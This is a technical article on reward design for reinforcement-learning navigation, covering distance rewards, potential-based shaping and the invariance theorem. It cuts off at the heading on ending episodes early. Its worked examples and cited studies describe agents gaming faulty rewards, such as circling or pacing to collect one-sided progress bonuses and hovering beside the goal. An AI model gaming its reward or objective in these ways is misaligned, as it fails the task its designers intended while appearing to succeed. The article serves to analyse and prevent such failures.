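# Reward hacking and local minima in reinforcement-learning navigation with distance-based rewards

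## The navigation task and two ways a distance reward can fail

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Navigation is one of its standard uses, such as getting a robot across a building to a given point or a figure on a grid round a wall. A navigation task usually has no built-in score that can serve as the reward, as a video game does, so the designer writes a formula by hand, often based on the distance to the goal.

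Such formulas go wrong in two ways. Sometimes the agent finds a way to earn the reward without reaching the goal, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Other times, reaching the goal would earn the most reward, but the agent learns a worse behavior, such as walking up to an obstacle and staying there. The two failures need different fixes and are easy to confuse.

### The task in formal terms

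Researchers usually write the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a *state*, such as its cell on a grid, and picks an *action*, such as a move to a neighbouring cell. The action leads to a new state and a reward. "Markov" means that the new state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the agent's earlier route. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. During training the policy is partly random and gives each action a probability. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which ends when the agent arrives, runs out of time or, in some tasks, crashes.

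Training tries to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the twelfth move adds 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.90 to the return; with γ = 0.9, it adds only 0.31. One policy counts as better than another if its average return is higher. Reaching the destination, which is the true goal, affects this comparison only to the extent that the formula rewards it.

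A common training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. The agent runs its current policy for a while and records the results. A second learned function estimates the return to expect from each state, and an action's *advantage*, Â, is how much better the action turned out than that estimate. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. To keep a single batch of experience from changing the policy too much, PPO maximizes the average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Â), where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, if an action had probability 0.25 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.30 doesn't increase this objective any further. The agent then gathers new experience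 with the updated policy and repeats the process.

PPO is a policy-gradient method. The gradient is taken with respect to the policy's parameters, not the agent's position on the floor. Rewards enter the calculation only as numbers the agent has collected. The reward formula therefore does not have to be smooth, but a reward the agent has never collected has no effect on what it learns.

### Why designers add distance

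The simplest reward for navigation, and the most faithful to the task, is 1 if the distance d to the goal is at most some threshold δ, and 0 otherwise (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019, *Keeping Your Distance*). This is a *sparse reward*, meaning that the agent receives it only on reaching the goal. It gives the agent no incentive to do anything else. But until the agent first reaches the goal, every reward is 0, so PPO has no basis for favoring one action over another. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, a 2025 paper on unrewarded subgoals, describes this as the "sparsity (even absence) of informative gradients".

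How hard it is to learn from a sparse reward depends on the map. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained PPO agents on 9×9 grids where a line of wall with a single opening separated the start from the goal. Each agent saw only a 7×7 patch of its surroundings. With a sparse reward, all ten runs learned the task, and final success averaged 100%. When the wall was replaced with lava, which ends the episode on contact, average success fell to 76%, and one run in ten never learned. After the early phase, most failed episodes were timeouts rather than deaths in the lava, and 88% of the timeouts ended without the agent having crossed the line, so the agents were mainly failing to find the opening. In a larger maze with continuous movement, Trott and colleagues tried two methods designed for sparse rewards. One relabels failed attempts as successes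 at reaching wherever they ended, and the other rewards the agent for curiosity. Each found the goal in one run out of five.

A *shaped reward* adds terms that guide learning before the agent has ever reached the goal. Distance is the obvious candidate, since the designer already needs it to check for arrival. Trott and colleagues study a version that gives 1 if d ≤ δ and −d otherwise, based on where the episode ends. An attempt that stops three metres short gets a higher reward than one that stops five metres short, so the policy can improve long before its first success.

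### Rewards made of pieces

Most navigation rewards in use have more than two cases. A general form looks like this:

- on arrival (d ≤ δ): a goal bonus
- on collision: a penalty
- near the goal: one formula in d, perhaps with extra terms
- far from the goal: another formula in d

A reward like this is *piecewise-smooth*. It varies smoothly with the agent's position or movement inside each region, but has jumps or kinks at the borders. A jump is a sudden change in value, and a kink is a sudden change in slope where the value stays continuous.

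In *RVN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that steer by camera, the agent gets a reward of 1.0 on arrival and −0.1 on collision. On every other step, its reward is the reduction in its distance to the goal minus a time penalty of 0.01. In *Think before Go* (2026), the robot has to find the spot from which someone took a photograph. Its reward depends only on distance and time until it is within one metre of the spot, where turning towards the photographed view also earns reward. The underwater vehicle in *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) gets extra rewards as it passes 25, 50 and 75% of its course.

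Some of the jumps are much larger than the distance term. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) combines a smooth distance term, 1 − tanh(d/σ), which never exceeds 1 per step, with +2000 for arrival, −200 for a collision and −10 for leaving the walkable area. Until the agent first reaches the goal, it learns only from the distance term and any penalties it incurs.

Kinks in a reward function are easier to overlook. The robot-arm reward in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) includes a term proportional to max(0, dₜ₋₁ − dₜ). This term rewards the arm for getting closer but doesn't penalize it for moving away, so that it can make detours around obstacles. The full reward also includes a penalty of −d on every step. On its own, the max term would be dangerous because an agent could keep collecting reward by repeatedly moving away and coming back.

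### A small map with a trap

One grid can show both failures. The goal G is at (0,0) and the start S is at (−6,0). A wall fills x = −1 from y = −2 to y = 2, and two arms extend from it towards the start, along y = 2 and y = −2, for x from −4 to −1. Every other cell is free. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves the agent in place.

```
   y
   3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
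   2  .  .  #  #  #  #  .  .
   1  .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .
   0  S  .  .  .  T  #  G  .
  -1  .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .
  -2  .  .  #  #  #  #  .  .
  -3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   x -6 -5 -4 -3 -2 -1  0  1
```

*Straight-line distance* on a grid is the number of moves the agent would need if there were no walls, |x| + |y|. *Geodesic distance* is the length of the shortest path that respects the walls. At the start and in the next three cells, only a move to the right lowers the straight-line distance. An agent that always lowers it therefore walks directly to T, at (−2,0), where no available move lowers it further.

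| Cell | (−6,0) | (−5,0) | (−4,0) | (−3,0) | (−2,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Geodesic distance | 12 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

At (−2,0) the goal is two moves away by the first measure and fourteen by the second. The fourteen-move route goes three left, three up, five right and three down (or the mirror image below). By the second measure, the agent is farther from the goal than when it started. Each of the three free neighbouring cells is at distance 3 by the first measure, which makes (−2,0) a *local minimum* of that distance, a place other than the goal from which every small move raises the distance. To get out, the agent has to increase this distance from 2 to 8, at the outer corner (−5,3), before it starts to fall.

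Robots encounter the same shape in real buildings. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot with a laser scanner and no map may reach a dead end by moving closer to its goal, and may first have to move away from the goal to reach it.

### A faulty reward and a failed search

Two rewards can be compared on this map. Reward A gives 1 for every move that lowers the straight-line distance to the goal, 0 for any other move, and 10 on arrival. Reward B uses the two-case formula of Trott and colleagues, which gives 1 if the episode's last cell is the goal and otherwise minus the straight-line distance from that cell to the goal. The returns below were calculated by hand, with a limit of 100 moves and no discounting.

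| Behaviour | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to (−2,0) and stay | 4 | −2 |
| Walk to (−2,0), then step back and forth until time runs out | 52 | −2 |
| Take a shortest path to the goal | 19 | 1 |

Under reward A, pacing in front of the wall earns 52, while walking to the goal earns 19. The reward is faulty, and a better learning algorithm would only find the pacing sooner. This is *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns a high reward as written but fails the intended task.

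Under reward B, reaching the goal earns the most, but the agent has difficulty finding the route. Suppose the policy already stops at (−2,0). An episode that ends one cell away earns −3, and one that ends at the outer corner earns −8, so PPO makes the moves that led there less probable. The first stopping place that earns more than −2 is one cell from the goal on the far side, thirteen moves into the detour. If the agent picked its moves uniformly at random, only 8 of the 4¹⁴ possible sequences of fourteen moves would take it from (−2,0) to the goal, about one in 34 million. Longer routes raise the odds of reaching the goal, but a policy that has learned to stop tries other moves far less often than a random one. The policy is at a *local optimum of learning*, meaning that no small change improves it, although a better policy exists.

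Both failures have turned up in experiments. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a reward related to reward A. Their reward gave a bonus for any reduction in straight-line distance and no penalty for an increase. None of 20 runs learned to reach the goal, and the trained agents looped in almost every test episode. Looping collected a bonus of 11.0 to 11.5 per episode, whereas an agent that walks to the goal would get about 2 in total, according to the published formula. When the researchers rewarded the same distance in a form that leaves the best policies unchanged, the success rate on the walled grid was 97%, so the form of the bonus caused the failure. However, PPO works with discounted returns, and at γ = 0.99 the researchers put the value of endless pacing at about 2.0 at most, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal. They claim only that the best policy *can* change.

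Trott and colleagues give the clearest example of a failed search. They trained PPO with a distance reward in their maze, and it never reached the goal in five runs. The agent settled on exploiting a corridor at the top of the maze. Any end point short of the goal earned a negative reward and reaching the goal earned 1, so the reward did not favour the corridor over the goal. The maze was also solvable, since PPO found the goal in all five runs after the researchers changed how they trained it.

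In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) uses "reward hacking" only for solutions that earn more reward than the intended one. He calls it the exception and says that, in his experience, poor local optima are much more common. This is a practitioner's impression from 2018, and he gives no count. One of his examples involves a distance reward. A simulated two-part arm had to bring its tip to a target, but its random initial settings produced extreme forces that made it spin, and training never corrected this.

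Other authors use these terms less carefully. Gu and colleagues use "local minimum" and "local optimum" interchangeably for a place where a robot gets stuck. In training, a local optimum is a property of the policy, whereas the cell (−2,0) is a local minimum of the distance whether or not an agent is trained. *Sight Over Site* (2025), a paper on inspection robots, credits a movement term with helping the agent escape local minima, meaning stagnation at a single position. Theorists also have a formal definition of a hackable reward, which is stricter than these informal uses. Some cases can't be classified because too little is known about them. Irpan repeats a colleague's account of an agent that was supposed to navigate a room but learned to walk out of bounds immediately, because that ended the episode with zero reward while staying risked negative rewards. The search failed if reaching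 the goal would have earned more than zero in total, and the reward formula was faulty if penalties on the way would have cancelled out the goal reward, but the account doesn't give enough detail to tell which happened.

Watching the agent does not reveal which failure has occurred either. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained agents with a smaller 5×5 view and a policy-preserving distance bonus, measured along the shortest open path. On the walled grid, 3 of 10 runs never learned, and those agents circled until time ran out in every test episode, just like the agents with the faulty bonus. The researchers suspected a small positive reward that this bonus gives on every step, even to an agent that stands still. They turned it into a penalty, but 2 of 10 new runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. To tell the two failures apart, one has to compare the discounted return of circling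 with that of a policy that reaches the goal.

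## Choosing how distance is paid: level, progress or potential difference

To compare the return from circling with the return from reaching the goal, a designer has to know how much reward the formula gives for a *closed loop*, a series of moves that ends in the cell where it began. A loop brings the agent no closer to the goal, but if its total reward is positive, the agent can keep collecting that reward by repeating the loop until time runs out.

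Let d be the distance before a move and d′ the distance after it. A *level reward* depends only on the agent's position after the move, for instance −d′ or 10 − d′. A *progress reward* is the reduction in distance, d − d′. *Potential-based shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor, s and s′ are the states before and after the move, and the potential Φ is any function of the state. The obvious potential for navigation is the negative of the distance. It adds d − γd′, which is the progress reward with the new distance multiplied by γ.

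One example is the loop on the small map from (−3,0) to (−2,0) and back, where the straight-line distance goes from 3 to 2 and back to 3. The last row of the table shows the one-sided bonus from the previous section.

| Form | Reward per move | Loop, γ = 1 | Loop, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, negative | −d′ | −5 | −4.97 |
| Level, positive | 10 − d′ | 15 | 14.93 |
| Progress | d − d′ | 0 | 0.01 |
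| Potential, Φ = −d | d − γd′ | 0 | 0.06 |
| One-sided progress | max(0, d − d′) | 1 | 1 |

The sign of a level reward affects whether the agent benefits from prolonging the episode. Both versions in the table rank the cells identically, but adding 10 to the level changes the total reward for a loop from −5 to 15. A positive level rewards the agent for every step it stays alive, so it may hover beside the goal instead of reaching it and ending the episode. A negative level penalizes every step, which encourages the agent to finish quickly but can also make an early crash attractive. Trott and colleagues avoid both effects by giving the level reward only once, based on where the episode ends, so extra loops on the way don't change it.

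The progress reward is positive when the agent moves closer to the goal and negative by the same amount when it moves back. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, a set of standard test environments, compute it as (D_last − D_now)β and add a separate reward each time the agent reaches the goal. The documentation calls β a discount factor, but in this formula it only scales the reward and is unrelated to the discount factor γ.

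With γ = 0.99, the progress reward still gives the agent a small gain for pacing back and forth. The agent receives 1 now and loses 1 a move later, when the loss counts for only 0.99. Pacing forever earns 0.01 + 0.01γ² + 0.01γ⁴ + …, or about 0.5 in total, which is negligible beside a goal bonus of 10 but not beside one of 0.5. The proof below shows that the 0.06 in the potential row, though larger, is not a gain of this kind.

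### The bicycle that rode in circles

The classic example of a rewarded loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. The agent used Sarsa(λ), which learns a value for each action in each state and spreads credit for a reward over the actions leading up to it.

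*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article from the same year, described the balancing problem on its own. The agent received the bicycle's lean, its first and second derivatives, and the angle and angular speed of the handlebars. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and could also shift its weight to one side. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. On average it needed about 500 falls before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. The punishment did not depend on the direction of travel, so getting the bicycle to a destination required something more.

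Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, without punishing it for driving away. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on reward shaping. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and they remark that the reward function "actually rewarded" this. About half of any such circle heads towards a distant goal, so the agent collected the bonus on that half and received no penalty on the other. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's looping grid agents had the same one-sided bonus 28 years later.

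The quoted passage shows that circling earned reward, but not whether it earned more than reaching the goal, which depends on the size of the goal reward. Circling may therefore have been the best policy under the formula, or just one that was easy to find.

Klassen illustrates the fault with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Every move gives a reward of −1, except the move that reaches the goal, which gives 100. If each move towards the goal also gives a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back give a total of (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, and without discounting the agent can repeat them to collect reward indefinitely. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because the round trip then gives −2, as it did without the bonus.

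### Loops hidden in published formulas

Few designers now omit the penalty for moving away from the goal. Making it slightly too small is an easier mistake, and two published rewards do so. The sums below come from the reward formulas, and neither paper reports an agent exploiting the loop of retreat and approach.

In *Holistic Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Training of Autonomous Navigation Systems*, Kästner, Meusel and colleagues (2023) trained simulated wheeled robots to move among obstacles with help from a route planner. Their distance term multiplies progress by 0.8 when the robot gets closer to the goal and by 0.6 when it gets farther away. Moving one metre closer and then one metre back therefore earns 0.8 and loses 0.6, for a net gain of 0.2. The term equals a symmetric progress reward of 0.6 per metre plus a bonus of 0.2 per metre for moving closer, and only the bonus rewards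 loops. Reaching the goal earns 45, so without discounting, 225 such round trips would earn as much.

The other terms have to be checked before calling this a loop that pays, because any of them could cancel the 0.2:

- A collision costs 50, and coming within 0.345 m of an obstacle costs 1.25. Neither affects a robot pacing in open space.
- A further term pays 0.2 per metre for approaching the nearest waypoint on the planned route and charges nothing for moving away. If the waypoint lies in the direction of the goal, the round trip now nets 0.4.
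- Within half a metre of a waypoint, the robot also earns 0.1 times its forward speed on each step.
- The turning penalty depends on the *change* in turning rate, so a robot driving in a steady circle pays nothing.

The total reward also includes a term, r_tc, that the paper never defines. It could be a time cost, which would fit the paper's statement that fewer steps bring a higher reward, but the paper also states that negative rewards are only for collisions and for getting too close to obstacles. If a one-metre round trip takes 20 steps, a time cost above 0.01 per step would more than cancel the 0.2.

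The results contain no evidence that reward loops dominated the agents' behavior. Six agents used this reward but differed in what they could observe. The best reached the goal without a collision in 97.3% of test episodes, so the formula did not prevent good navigation. The agent that received no information from the planner succeeded in 48.6%. Kästner and colleagues note that this agent and one other timed out most often and may have wandered the map without finding the goal. The cause could have been a reward loop or an ordinary failure to find the way, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which. The researchers deliberately kept the reward for approaching the goal small because moving closer is sometimes wrong, as in a dead end.

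The loop in the other formula comes from dividing by the distance to the goal after each move. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Environment for Particle Robot Navigation and Object Manipulation* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) simulates clusters of disc-shaped robots that can only expand and contract. No disc can travel alone, but a wave of expansions moves the whole cluster. The reward is the cluster's displacement toward the goal. Within a threshold distance D of the goal, the formula multiplies this displacement by D and divides it by the new distance, so that progress counts for more near the goal.

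If D = 5 and the agent moves along a straight line to the goal, moving from distance 2 to distance 1 gives a reward of 1 × 5/1 = 5, and moving back gives −1 × 5/2 = −2.5. The agent ends where it started with a net reward of 2.5. No other term offsets this gain, because the formula above is the entire reward and includes no bonus for arrival.

How much this matters depends on the size of the steps. Moving from 1.1 to 1 and back earns 0.5 − 0.455, or about 0.045. Ten such round trips cover the same total distance as one between 2 and 1, but earn 0.45 instead of 2.5. The gain approaches zero as the steps get smaller. This suggests using D × ln(d/d′) as the reward inside the threshold. A move from 2 to 1 then earns 3.47, and the move back incurs a penalty of 3.47, regardless of how many steps each takes.

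Even outside the threshold, the formula only approximates a progress reward. It measures displacement along the line that pointed to the goal *before* the move, so a sidestep at right angles to that line gives a reward of 0. At distance 10, a sidestep of length 1 leaves the agent at distance √101 ≈ 10.05. The agent can then receive 0.05 for moving back in to 10, and repeat this all the way round the goal. Using the actual distance before the move minus the actual distance after it as the reward removes this gain.

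Shen and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, including PPO, on three navigation tasks. In eight of the nine combinations, the cluster ended up less than one unit closer to the goal, although it travelled about as far as a cluster under a hand-written controller. The reward may not explain all of this unproductive motion. The large gain from looping exists only within a threshold distance of the goal, which the paper doesn't give, and the agents may never have got that close. The researchers suggest that random search seldom finds a good joint action for so many robots, a problem that repairing the loop would not fix.

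### The invariance theorem

A real map has too many loops to check one by one. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a form of bonus that makes the check unnecessary. It also traces some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that lack this form.

Their theorem concerns a task with reward R and the same task with reward R + F, where

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

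for some function Φ of the state. Every policy that is optimal with R + F is optimal with R, and the reverse also holds. The γ in F has to be the same one that discounts the return. If γ = 1, two further conditions apply: every policy must eventually reach an end state, and Φ must be 0 there for the identities below to hold.

The proof that this form is sufficient takes a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping adds to its return

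[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After N moves only the two ends are left:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to 0 if the run continues forever and Φ is bounded, and it equals 0 if the run ends in a state where Φ = 0. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies keep the same order. This also holds when moves are random, because the change is the same for every possible run and therefore for the average.

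Klassen proves the theorem differently, using the equations that define the best achievable return from each state. He adds that the expected return from a state s falls by exactly Φ(s) under every policy, not just the best one. A nearly optimal policy therefore remains nearly optimal, which matters because training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy.

The 0.06 in the table is part of a fixed total. With Φ = −d, an agent that starts at distance 3 and goes on forever collects 3 in discounted shaping reward, no matter what it does. If it makes the two-move loop, it receives 0.0597 and returns to distance 3 with another 3 still to come. Two moves of discounting reduce that 3 to 2.9403, so the total is still 3. The loop gives the agent part of the total earlier, with no net gain.

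An agent that never moves from the starting cell S earns a shaping reward of (1 − 0.99) × 6 = 0.06 on every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 6 over an endless run. An agent that takes the twelve-move route to the goal also earns 6 in shaping, so only the true reward for arrival separates the two. Rewarding an agent for standing still can't change which policy is best in an endless run, but that doesn't settle whether it hampers learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this reward when some of their runs failed.

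A plain progress reward lacks this neutrality when γ is below 1. Since d − d′ = (d − γd′) − (1 − γ)d′, it equals potential-based shaping minus a small penalty on every step, which at γ = 0.99 is a hundredth of the new distance. Over an endless run, standing at S gives a return of 0 and the twelve-move route gives 5.48, so here the penalty favours going to the goal. On a map where the quickest route goes far from the goal and a slower one stays close to it, the penalty would slightly favour the slower route. The effect is usually small for γ near 1, and multiplying the new distance by γ in the reward removes it.

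### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also call the potential form a necessary condition. They mean that any other bonus may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). Every bonus of another form changes the best policy on at least one task, but it may still be harmless on the task at hand.

A bonus that isn't a difference of potentials can change which route is best, as is easiest to see without discounting. With such a bonus, there are two routes between the same two states that collect different total bonuses. If the totals differ by 1 and the true rewards favor the route with the smaller bonus by 0.5, adding the bonus puts the other route ahead by 0.5, and the agent learns the wrong one. When the bonus is a difference of potentials, both routes collect the same total, because it depends only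 on where a route begins and ends.

A one-sided bonus is safe if the agent is in a corridor where it can't turn back, or if the goal reward is large enough. On the small map with γ = 0.99, pacing under reward A is worth at most about 50, so reaching the goal on the twelfth move for a reward of 100, worth 89.5, would still be better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises every change to the reward that preserves the best policies of a *given* task. These changes include more than potential differences. For example, a designer may lower the reward of any action that is already inferior. But the designer has to know which actions are inferior, and someone who knew that for every state would not need to train an agent. A designer can safely add a potential difference without having solved the map.

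### What happens when the episode ends

Training episodes are finite, and the proof does not fully cover that case. After N moves, the shaping rewards sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the first term depends on where the agent stops. If that term differs between policies, the shaping is no longer neutral.

Suppose the small map has γ = 1, a time limit of 100 moves and a true reward of 1 for arrival. A designer who prefers positive numbers might set Φ = 10 − d but make Φ = 0 at the goal, because the theorem requires 0 at the end state. An agent that reaches the goal then receives 0 − Φ(S) = −4 in shaping and 1 for arriving, a return of −3. An agent that stands at S until time runs out receives 4 − 4 = 0, so standing still is the better policy.

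The mistake is to treat arrival, but not the time limit, as the end of an episode. If the potential Φ is 0 at both, the agent that stands still gets −4 and the agent that arrives gets −3, a difference of 1, as in the original task.

Setting Φ = −d prevents this particular problem, since no cell has a higher potential than the goal, but shaping can still reverse the order of other outcomes. Suppose that hitting the wall ends the episode with a reward of −1. An agent that walks into the wall from (−2,0) has cut its distance from 6 to 2, so it collects 4 in shaping and finishes with 3, while an agent that stands still at S earns 0. Without shaping, the crash would have earned −1 and standing still 0. If Φ = 0 at every kind of ending, the crash earns 5, standing still 6 and arrival 7. Each total is 6 higher than it would be without shaping, so the original order is preserved.

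A non-zero potential at the end of an episode does no harm if every policy finishes in the same state. In Klassen's four-position example, the goal has a potential of 9, and every policy receives the same 9. In a navigation task, episodes can end in arrival, a crash or a timeout, so a non-zero final potential can do harm.

If the potential is set to zero at a timeout, the last move earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s). With Φ = −d, this reward is larger the farther the agent is from the goal. It only cancels the potential term left over from earlier shaping rewards, but an agent that can't observe the clock will see it as a random bonus. An alternative is to treat the time limit as an interruption and, in training, add an estimate of the return the agent would have earned from its last state. With shaping, the correct estimate already contains −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term.

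### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem says which policies are best. It contains nothing about how long an agent takes to find one, or whether it ever does.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this limit precise for Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move it shifts the estimate by a fraction α of the error,

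r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. Wiewiora compared two such agents. One receives the shaping reward F. The other receives no shaping, but its table starts out with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

The two agents make identical corrections throughout training if they go through the same experience. The shaped agent's error contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because its reward includes F. The other agent's error contains the same two terms because its starting values add Φ(s′) to the discounted maximum and Φ(s) to the estimate subtracted from it. So their first corrections are equal, and by induction all later ones are too. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between the entries for one state, so the agents also behave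 alike. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, the family of methods used in the bicycle experiment.

On this view, potential-based shaping is a first guess at the value of each state, and a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results that the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its initial estimates are below the true values. The growth is only polynomial if the estimates are above the true values and the moves have no randomness. An agent that starts with high estimates lowers them for each place it tries, so it moves on to places it hasn't been, where the estimates are still high.

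The small map shows the difference with two potentials that are interchangeable under the theorem. Here γ = 0.99 and α = 1, only arrival gives a true reward, and the agent always chooses the action with the highest estimate.

With Φ = −d, the estimate for every action at (−2,0) starts at −2. If the agent bumps into the wall, it stays where it is, and the estimate for bumping becomes 0.99 × (−2) = −1.98. That is now the highest of the four, so the agent bumps again and the estimate rises to −1.96. The agent will keep bumping forever unless something makes it act at random.

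With Φ = 10 − d, the estimate for every action there starts at 8. One bump lowers the estimate for bumping to 7.92, so the agent tries something else. Adding the constant 10 does not change how policies rank in an endless run, but it turns a small reward for standing still into a small penalty. Some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's PPO runs still failed after a similar change, so getting the sign right does not guarantee success.

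The theorem implies that PPO would make the same update with or without shaping if its estimates were perfect. Shaping lowers the expected return of a state by Φ(s) and that of each action in the state by the same amount. PPO learns from the advantage, which is the difference between the two, so Φ cancels.

Any benefit must come from errors in the estimated return. Early in training, the learned estimate doesn't yet reflect the potential, so a step towards the goal brings more reward than predicted, and PPO makes that step more probable. As the estimate improves, this difference shrinks and the guidance fades. The guidance also depends on evaluating each action by the rewards soon after it. If PPO used the full sum of rewards over an endless run, the telescoping would cancel the guidance from the outset.

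This fits Khabibullaev and Dandekar's results on the walled grid, where the potential-based bonus didn't improve on the sparse reward alone. Their task was small enough for the sparse reward to work, so the bonus might still help on larger maps.

The choice of Φ determines how good the temporary guidance is. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state. He presents a grid experiment in which each move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. The designers therefore estimate the return as minus the Manhattan distance to the goal (horizontal plus vertical distance) divided by 0.8. They also test a potential half that size.

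On the small map, with a cost of 1 per move and no discounting, the ideal potential is minus the geodesic distance. The total reward, including shaping, is then 0 for each move along a shortest path, −1 for each bump into a wall and −2 for each move that increases this distance, so the immediate reward is enough for the agent to distinguish good moves from bad ones. The theorem holds for both this potential and one based on straight-line distance, but the latter is −2 at (−2,0), where the ideal is −14.

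### Paying for each approach only once

A simpler way to stop an agent from collecting reward twice for the same progress is to reward that progress only the first time. Suppose reward A gives 1 only when the agent gets closer to the goal than at any earlier point in the episode. The return for pacing in front of the wall falls from 52 to 4, the same as for walking there and staying. The return for the shortest path to the goal falls from 19 to 16. Without discounting, the rewards for progress add up to the starting distance minus the closest distance reached, so an agent that reaches the goal always collects the full 6.

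The drawback is that the reward now depends on the agent's past. An agent that takes the detour directly from S is rewarded at (−1,3), where its distance falls to 4 for the first time. An agent that has already been to (−2,0) gets nothing there, because its record is already 2, and it gets no further reward until it reaches (0,1), one move from the goal. The agents that most need guidance out of the pocket therefore receive the least. The same move from the same cell can bring different rewards, which violates the Markov assumption unless the agent's state includes the record.

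Once the state includes the closest distance so far, this reward becomes a potential difference, with Φ equal to minus that distance. One of the experiments Klassen presents uses the same idea for subgoals. The agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal, and the state includes the flags it already has. With n subgoals done and about t moves needed to reach the goal directly, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. Each flag raises the potential by t/5, and the agent can't earn that amount again because it can't put a flag back.

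Milestone bonuses like those of the underwater vehicle need the same protection. Otherwise, the vehicle could collect the same bonus repeatedly by turning back and crossing the halfway mark again. Recording which bonuses it has already received prevents this but doesn't make the reward neutral. A vehicle that passes three milestones and then stops keeps all three bonuses, whereas a true potential would cancel them when the episode ended. With heavy discounting, early bonuses can even outweigh the reward for reaching the goal by a long detour.

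## Setting the goal bonus, time cost and crash penalty

A reward without profitable loops can still make the agent hover beside the goal or crash on purpose, because arriving and crashing both usually end the episode. The relative sizes of the goal bonus, the reward or cost of each step, and the crash penalty determine whether arriving, waiting or crashing gives the highest return.

### Hovering beside the goal

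Suppose a designer gives the level reward 1/(1 + d′) for every move that doesn't reach the goal, and a bonus B for the move that does. At (0,1) on the small map, one cell from the goal, the agent can stay where it is by bumping into the wall beside it. Each bump earns 0.5. With γ = 0.99, bumping forever earns

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50

If B is below 50, the best policy is to stop one cell short of the goal and stay there. The returns from the start S, calculated for an endless run, show how bad the deal can be:

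| Behaviour from S | B = 20 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to (−2,0) and stay | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Go round the wall and stay at (0,1) | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| Go round the wall and arrive | 20.0 | 91.7 |

With a bonus of 20, even sitting in the dead end earns more than arriving.

In general, the goal bonus has to exceed c/(1 − γ), where c is the reward per step for waiting beside the goal. If c = 0.5, the bonus must exceed 5 when γ = 0.9 and 500 when γ = 0.999. Raising γ to help the agent plan longer routes can therefore make a working bonus too small, even if the reward formula stays the same.

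*SCoCaT* (2026), a paper on spacecraft docking, proves that hovering beats entering the goal when the goal gives no reward and ends all further reward, because entering "forfeits the remaining horizon". The paper also covers a case in which the spacecraft keeps receiving reward after it docks. The hovering reward is 0.99 times as large as the docked one, so docking should win narrowly if only the reward weights matter. However, CaT, the training method the paper examines, treats a broken constraint as a chance that the episode ends. With a chance of 0.3 per step at the dock, the docked state keeps only 0.7 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.7), or 2.3%, of its value, and hovering wins easily.

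### Ending the episode early

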